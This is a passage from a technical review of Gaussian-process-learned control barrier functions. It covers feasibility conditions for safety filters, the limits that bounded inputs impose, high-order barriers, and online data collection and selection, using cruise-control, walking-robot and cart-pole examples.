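The same steps in (b) give 0.11u² + u ≤ 0. This holds only for u between −9.1 and 0, where the right side is negative, so no command satisfies the constraint. The necessary condition still holds, since ψC⁻¹ψᵀ is 6.8, well above β² = 4, but only because the GP predicts a violation with high confidence. At u = −1.39, the predicted value of the constraint is 2.6 standard deviations below zero.

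In (c), B falls slowly enough without a command that u = 0 easily satisfies the constraint. In (d), u = 0 narrowly fails because the prediction is 0.9 and the margin is 1, but u = 0.5 satisfies the constraint because the prediction rises to 1.15 and the margin only to 1.04.

In the later paper, Castañeda and colleagues write that without a negative λ† the program has a solution only if commands close to zero can ensure safety. Case (d) qualifies this remark, since a command of zero fails there and one of 7.9 works. The feasible commands can also lie around a value that the data cover well. In the earlier example, a hundred measurements at u = 1 left σ at 0.01 there and at 0.71 for u = 0. With β = 2, w = 0.5 and v = −0.4, λ† is about 1.75, but u = 1 still satisfies the constraint because the prediction is 0.1 and the margin is 0.02. The GP predicts that u = 0 violates it.

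Their practical concern still holds after the correction. With s = 0.09 and the other values as in the table, the program has a solution only while v is at least 0.55. As the car approaches the one ahead, γ(B) shrinks and v can drop below that value, leaving the controller with no command. A negative λ† rules this out, since λ† does not depend on v.

### Commands too large to apply

That independence from v is also the theorem's main weakness. The theorem places no limit on u, and λ† does not show how large the safe command must be. For v = −1 in the example, the smallest safe command is 1/|λ†|, which is 4 when the input's effect is known exactly, 11.1 in (a), and 100 when s = 0.06 and λ† = −0.01. If the actuator can deliver at most 10, case (a) has no usable solution, even though λ† is negative.

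The confidence bound is also limited, because the paper's theorem on β covers only a bounded set of commands. A very large α may fall outside that set. Enlarging the set increases the information gain and therefore β, which raises λ† and may make it positive. Fiedler and colleagues' multiplier depends only on the recorded data, so it would avoid this circularity, but the actuator's limit would remain.

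Even when the model is exact, limits on the commands can leave the safety constraint without a solution, because the usual definition of a CBF allows commands of any size. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes feasibility under input limits as a concern of much CBF research. One remedy is to remove from the safe set the states from which the limited commands cannot preserve safety.

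Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) raise this objection for learned models in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*. They argue that earlier methods that learn the CBF constraint and update the GP during operation may need arbitrarily large commands at those updates, so the methods' guarantees lapse once commands have limits. Their alternative also needs the ratio of the GP's mean to its standard deviation to be large enough. It applies to a narrower class of systems, in which the linear part of the dynamics is known and the input's effect has a known sign and a positive lower bound. In return, their safety filter reduces to a quadratic program.

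Mestres and Cortes (2023), in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*, give a condition that does account for the size of the command. Suppose that some command of length at most M satisfies the true CBF constraint with room m to spare. That same command satisfies the learned constraint, with high probability, if

largest singular value of G < m / (2β√(1 + M²)).

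For any command within the limit, σ is at most the singular value times √(1 + M²), though the largest σ reached may be much smaller. The factor of 2 covers both the possible prediction error and the margin that the constraint subtracts. If M is the actuator's limit, meeting the condition guarantees that a usable command exists.

But the condition can be very conservative. In case (a), if M = 20 and the prediction is exact, u = 20 leaves m = 9. The condition requires m to exceed 40, even though u = 20 already satisfies the learned constraint. The user must also know M and m for a plant whose dynamics are uncertain.

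Castañeda and colleagues keep the safety constraint strict and leave the command unlimited. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) does the opposite. Its filter controls how fast the command changes, never relaxes the actuator's range and rate limits, and allows slack only in the constraints that keep the machine away from obstacles. The filter's optimization problem had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test, but safety is only approximate because a neural network supplies the barrier function.

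### Stability and continuity

Mestres and Cortes also object to the slack in the CLF constraint, because a controller that may relax stability at any time does not guarantee it. They apply the same test to the CLF constraint, with its own margin. If the same command passes both tests, the two learned constraints have a common solution with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is hard to achieve near the target, where the room to spare in the CLF constraint shrinks to zero, so even slight uncertainty about V's rate of change makes the CLF test fail.

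A solution at every state doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because the proof that a CBF keeps the state in the safe set also assumes a Lipschitz controller. A command that jumps between neighbouring states can also make an actuator chatter. For a safety filter with a fixed data set, Castañeda and colleagues later proved that the command is locally Lipschitz wherever λ† is negative, provided that the functions in the program are twice differentiable. For programs with several cone constraints, Mestres and Cortes show that if some command satisfies all the constraints strictly at a state, the smallest command that satisfies them is continuous there. It is locally Lipschitz if, in addition, the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent.

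The exact condition has also been useful outside GP-based control. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (Mestres, Long and colleagues, 2023) studies constraints that must hold for every probability distribution close to a set of recorded samples. These also lead to cone constraints, and the paper uses the three cases to derive one necessary and one sufficient test. With many samples, these tests are much faster than solving the program.

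### Constraints that the command reaches only indirectly

The theorem assumes that the command directly affects the rate of change of B. In the cruise-control example it does, because B = z − 1.8v contains the speed. With a fixed minimum gap of 30 m, the barrier would be h = z − 30, whose rate of change is 14 − v. The wheel force would appear only in the second derivative, so the assumption would not hold.

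High-order CBFs handle such cases by building a chain of functions that starts from h and ends when the command appears. Each new function is the time derivative of the previous function plus a strictly increasing function α of that previous function. Aali and Liu (2024), in *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, extend the learning method to these chains. They prove that the model errors add up linearly along the chain only if each α is linear, α(y) = ky with k > 0. The combined mismatch is then still a scalar that is affine in the command, so a GP with an ADP-type kernel can learn it and the filter is still an SOCP.

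The necessary condition carries over with little change. For a sufficient condition, Aali and Liu require the counterpart of F to be negative definite (all its eigenvalues are negative). This is equivalent to λ† < 0 when there is one command, but it can never hold with two or more, because the matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. Their argument needs only one safe direction, so replacing their condition with λ† < 0 would repair the argument.

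They tested the method on a car and a car suspension, each with one control input. The car had four times its modelled mass and had to obey the 30 m rule, while the suspension had to keep the body from rising more than 6 cm. The nominal controllers broke these limits, and the learned ones, using 119 and 174 data points respectively, kept to them. In the suspension test, all masses, springs and dampers were 2.25 times their modelled values. These factors cancel in the motion without input, so the GP had to correct only the input's effect.

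### The cruise-control simulation

Castañeda and colleagues tested their 2021 controller on the car described earlier, with its mass and resistance at twice the modelled values. After about 7 seconds, a controller built on the nominal model let the gap fall below 1.8 seconds of travel.

They collected the training data in episodes. In the first, the car drove under the nominal controller until it violated the safety constraint. They trained the GPs on that run and let the new controller drive, stopping when the program had no solution or the car became unsafe. They then added the new data, retrained the GPs and ran another episode. The region of states in which the program had a solution grew from one episode to the next, and after 7 episodes and 189 data points it contained the whole run.

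The final controller kept B non-negative throughout and closely matched a controller that knew the true dynamics. Solving the program took 7.4 ms per step on a laptop, with a standard deviation of 4.2 ms.

In every interrupted run with the learned controller, the program stopped having a solution before the car became unsafe. The authors attribute this to the 95% confidence level, but they do not report the β they used. A few runs on one simulated car also cannot test that figure. The learning problem was easy because the mismatch in B is 0.000545u at every state, so the GP had to recover only a single constant.

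How they gathered the data is a more serious limitation. The first data set came from a run that continued until the car was unsafe. Here that meant only that the gap was slightly too short, but a robot that violates its constraint on stepping stones has already missed the stone. The later episodes stopped when the program had no solution, which is possible in a simulation, but a car on the road would still need a command.

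## 2022 to 2026: collecting and selecting data to keep a safe command available

A car with open road ahead mostly accelerates, so when it closes in on another car and has to brake, the GP may still have little data on braking. If λ† is positive at that point, the falling v can leave the filter without a solution. The 2021 theorem can be used to detect this problem but not to fix it.

In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Castañeda, Choi and colleagues used λ† to decide when to collect data and which command to try. This was the first version of their paper on recursive feasibility, which they revised in September 2023 and September 2024. Recursive feasibility means that the program has a solution at the current state and at every state the machine visits afterwards.

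### Testing the brakes early

The user chooses a small threshold ε > 0 and a measurement period τ. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It computes λ† at the current state from the data collected so far.
2. If λ† is below −ε, it solves the SOCP and applies the filtered command.
3. Otherwise it applies the safe command from the 2021 theorem, α · sgn(we†) · e†, with a large α.
4. After each such test command, and also once every period τ, it measures Δ and adds the result to the data set.

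In the car, step 3 means braking briefly while the road ahead is still clear. The periodic measurements are meant to improve performance, because a more accurate GP makes the filter less conservative.

The one-command example from 2021 shows what a single test does. Let k₁ = 0.25, k₂ = 0.09 and σₙ² = 0.01, and hold β = 2 and w = 0.5 fixed. Without data, the variance s of the command's effect equals k₂, so λ† = 4(0.09) − 0.25 = 0.11. The algorithm should have acted before λ† became positive, but the update works the same way. One measurement at this state with command u reduces the variance to

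s = k₂ − (k₂u)² / (k₁ + k₂u² + σₙ²).

| Measurements at this state | s | λ† |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | +0.11 |
| One at u = 1 | 0.067 | +0.02 |
| Any number at u = 1 | above 0.066 | above +0.01 |
| One at u = 2 | 0.038 | −0.10 |
| One at u = 0 and one at u = 1 | 0.016 | −0.19 |

At u = 1, most of the uncertainty in the measured sum Δ₁ + uΔ₂ comes from Δ₁, so repeating the test hardly helps. A larger command makes Δ₂ the main source of uncertainty. Coasting first also works because it determines Δ₁. Ordinary periodic measurements can therefore make a gentle test sufficient.

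With v = −1, no command satisfied the filter's constraint before the test at u = 2. After the test, every command of 2.8 or more satisfies it if the predictions stay the same.

In practice the measurement also changes w. If the result at u = 2 is one standard deviation (0.79) below the prediction, w drops to 0.27 and λ† ends at +0.08. If the result at u = 10 were also one standard deviation below its prediction, λ† would be −0.03. The test size needed therefore depends on a result the controller does not have yet.

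### The invariance theorem

Castañeda and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the algorithm keeps the state in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as the solution of the equations of motion exists. This probability covers the whole run because the GP's error bound holds for all states, commands and data set sizes at once. The guarantee also depends on a valid β, which has the problems described earlier.

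The proof starts from the fact that, for a fixed data set, λ† changes continuously with the state and so must reach −ε before it reaches zero. At −ε a safe direction still exists, so a large enough test command satisfies the learned constraint. As α grows, the remaining variance along e† at that state tends to zero. If the predicted effect along e† does not also vanish, a large enough α keeps λ† negative after the update. Every command the algorithm applies then satisfies the learned constraint and, with the stated probability, the true one.

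The authors must also show that the trajectory exists. Where λ† is negative, some command strictly satisfies the constraint. Since the filter's objective is also strongly convex, a standard theorem on parametric optimization implies that the filtered command is locally Lipschitz in the state. They know of no earlier result of this kind for cone programs with any number of commands. The command can still jump when new data arrive, so they use a theorem on switched systems to show that a unique solution exists for some positive time.

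That theorem gives no lower bound on the time. In principle, a solution could end because the updates come faster and faster and accumulate at one instant. The guarantee does not cover what happens after that.

The assumptions also restrict what the theorem can promise:

- **The barrier.** B must be a valid CBF for the true plant, as in the earlier papers.
- **The start.** λ† must be negative at the initial state. The initial data set may be empty, but then the model has to supply the knowledge. In the 2021 cruise-control example, the modelled effect of the wheel force on B's rate of change is 0.00109 per newton and the error is 0.000545. The initial error band for this effect must be wider than 0.000545 to contain the truth and narrower than 0.00109 to make λ† negative. The model must at least have the right sign for braking, and the GP's prior must express confidence in that sign.
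- **The trajectory.** LgB must never be zero, and neither may its prediction along the run. A test must not cancel the predicted effect in the direction it tested. Nobody can check the conditions on the predictions before the run, because they depend on data that the run will produce.
- **Smoothness.** The functions in the program must be twice differentiable in the state. Common kernels meet this condition.

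The objection about input limits also remains, although a test far from the boundary, where v is positive, is less likely to require a command too large for the actuator.

The periodic measurements leave a gap in the proof. The authors write that an equivalent argument keeps λ† negative after these updates, but that argument relies on a large command along the safe direction, and a periodic measurement uses whatever command the filter applies. Such a measurement cannot increase the variance, but it can reduce |w| and so push λ† above zero. The theorem also treats time as continuous, whereas with a digital controller ε must cover the most that λ† can rise between two control steps.

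### Two simulations and the cost of testing

In the cruise-control simulation, the car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the other car. Castañeda and colleagues compared five controllers:

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Quadratic program with the nominal model | Unsafe |
| SOCP with periodic measurements only, no prior data | No solution soon after the safety constraint becomes active, then unsafe |
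| Full algorithm, no prior data | Safe, with repeated braking |
| Full algorithm, with prior data | Safe, with no test braking |
| Quadratic program with the true dynamics | Safe |

The second and third controllers differ only in the test commands, so comparing them isolates the benefit of those commands. Without prior data, the test commands make the car brake from time to time on an open road, which the authors acknowledge clearly damages performance. They do not report how much time or speed the car loses. A good model or earlier data can prevent this loss, so they recommend combining both with online learning.

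A later version of the paper added a vehicle with a four-dimensional state: its position, heading and speed. The vehicle is controlled through yaw rate and acceleration, and must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 3 while chasing a target that moves between four surrounding points every 2.5 seconds. The true vehicle covers ground twice as fast as the model predicts and turns 1.5 times as fast as commanded. The model also omits drag and a slope. The slope's effect can be an arbitrary function of position, whereas the model in the car example is wrong only in its mass and rolling-resistance coefficients.

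With the filter built on the nominal model, the vehicle left the safe set. The algorithm started with no prior data and kept B positive throughout. When λ† reached the threshold, the vehicle steered away from the obstacle and slowed down, so the idea works with more than one command.

However, this barrier does not meet the theorem's condition on LgB. When the vehicle heads directly away from the obstacle's centre, neither turning nor accelerating changes B's rate of change, so LgB is zero. This state is harmless because the vehicle is already moving away. If the prediction is correct, λ† is still positive there, even though a test command would be pointless. The algorithm reacts only to λ†, so it cannot tell whether the model lacks data or the command has no effect on safety in that state.

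### Choosing a few points from thousands

Collecting more data makes σ slower to compute, because the computation time grows with the square of the number of data points N. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues reduced this to linear growth in *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023) by choosing a small set of M points at every control step.

The filter has a solution if the GP is accurate enough in one useful direction at the current state, whereas a general-purpose approximation is meant to keep the GP accurate everywhere. Choi and colleagues use the direction of w, the predicted LgB. A command of a given size is expected to raise B fastest in this direction. If the predicted benefit exceeds βσ for some command in this direction, a larger command in the same direction solves the program.

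This test is simpler than the λ† test but stricter. In the earlier two-command example, λ† is negative, but this test fails for every size of command because w gives the well-known and poorly known commands equal weight.

For each recorded point i, the algorithm computes a score

nᵢ = |cᵢ| / √kᵢ,

where cᵢ is the kernel covariance between measurement i and the effect of a command along w at the current state, and kᵢ is the prior variance of the measured quantity. A high score means that the measurement says a lot about the direction of interest. If the points were uncorrelated and free of noise, the M highest scores would give the best possible set.

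Real trajectories contain many near-duplicate points, so the highest scores may all come from one cluster. Finding the best set is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently, so Choi and colleagues use a quick approximation. Before the run, they mark every pair of points whose correlation is at least a threshold ε (unrelated to the trigger above). During each control step, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring point, discards every point paired with it, and repeats until it has M points. The total work grows as NM + M³.

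They prove that if all correlations in the chosen set are below ε and the noise is small enough, the set reduces the variance along w by at least

(1 − ε) / (1 + ε(M − 2)) · Σ nᵢ².

This bound motivates the method but is a weak guarantee, since the factor is only 0.003 for ε = 0.95 and M = 20, the values in their first example. The procedure also may not maximize the sum, because choosing one high-scoring point can exclude two that score nearly as high. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

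That first example is a simulated system with two state variables, two commands and 180 data points, 80 of them in dense clusters. Selecting the 20 highest-scoring points without removing duplicates often left the program without a solution, and the controller failed to stabilize the system. The full selection method succeeded with 20 points. A standard sparse GP also succeeded when the selection method supplied its reference points, but failed when they were evenly spaced.

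The two larger tests used a control step of 25 ms:

| | RABBIT walking robot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Hardware |
| Constraint | Stability (CLF) | Safety (CBF) |
| State variables / commands | 10 / 4 | 4 / 1 |
| All data points | 12,765 | 6,957 |
| Points selected per step | 30 | 40 |
| Mean time with all data | 238.3 ms | 60.4 ms |
| Mean time with selected data | 22.9 ms | 11.8 ms |

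RABBIT had twice its modelled mass and inertia. It fell during the fourteenth step with the nominal controller but completed all fifteen with the controller that used selected data. The controller that used all the data also completed them, but only because the simulation ignored its computing time. Even with selection, the computing time per control step had a standard deviation of 4.4 ms, so a real robot would probably miss the 25 ms deadline fairly often.

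The cart-pole is a motorized cart that must swing up a freely hanging pole and balance it. The cart had to stay within 0.35 m of the centre of its track. A filter built on the manufacturer's model violated this limit in several trials. The learned filter ran so slowly with all the data that the pole did not swing up properly. With 40 selected points, the cart stayed within the limit in all ten runs and balanced the pole within 20 seconds in six. In the other four, the filter prioritized the position limit over the task, as intended. The cart also stayed within the limit when a person pushed the pole.

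The ten safe runs are evidence that the learned filter works on hardware, but they give little information about rare failures. Even if one run in four were unsafe, ten safe runs in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Choi and colleagues chose β and adjusted the kernel by checking how well the error band covered the training data at δ = 0.01. This is practical, but it does not establish that the bound holds for new states.

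The experiment also did not test the online algorithm, because the team had gathered the data beforehand in two rounds of nine trajectories. The online guarantee would not cover this barrier anyway, because the motor voltage has no effect on B's rate of change when the cart is at the centre of the track. This happens because B contains the product of the cart's position and velocity.

Choi and colleagues also provide a fallback for when the program has no solution. It selects the command within the actuator's limits that violates the learned constraint least. This command has no safety guarantee, but the system's response to it can still provide useful data. In the one-command example with v = −1 and no data, the fallback selects u = 2.5. Recording the response would bring λ† to −0.14 if w stays the same.

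### Exploring after the filter fails

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) use their filter whenever it has a solution. When it has none, they learn by exploring with a bandit algorithm, a method for finding a good option through noisy trials, and use the CBF to guide the choice of commands. They prove that this achieves safety without a prior model or a backup controller, and they know of no earlier learning-based method that does so.

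An earlier version, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023), sets out assumptions that replace the missing model. The user must know a valid CBF and limits on how fast the state can change and how steeply the CBF varies. The safe set and the set of available commands must be bounded. At every state, some available command must satisfy the true CBF constraint by at least a fixed margin. As in the Berkeley work, the unknown dynamics must belong to the kernel's function space, with a known bound on their norm.

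The speed limits give the controller time to learn. Suppose the CBF's value is 4 when the filter has no solution, and can fall by at most 10 per second. The machine then stays in the safe set for at least 0.4 seconds, enough for 40 measurements at 100 per second. Capone and colleagues show that the filter regains a solution in time if the sampling frequency is high enough. They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter.

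Capone and colleagues' method requires a safety margin, which may mean enlarging the safe set slightly. They therefore advise choosing the set so that a small excursion beyond its nominal boundary is not catastrophic. The method also needs sensors and actuators fast enough to try several commands, including some that may worsen the situation, before the margin runs out.

The choice between the two methods depends on what the designer already knows about the system. A carmaker knows that brakes slow a car, so λ† can be negative from the start, and early tests do not involve experiments close to a collision. If even the sign of a machine's response to commands is unknown, Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm has no safe direction to begin with. Capone and colleagues' method can still start if the designer can justify the speed limits and the sampling is fast enough. It also handles bounded commands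 explicitly, which is an advantage in both cases.
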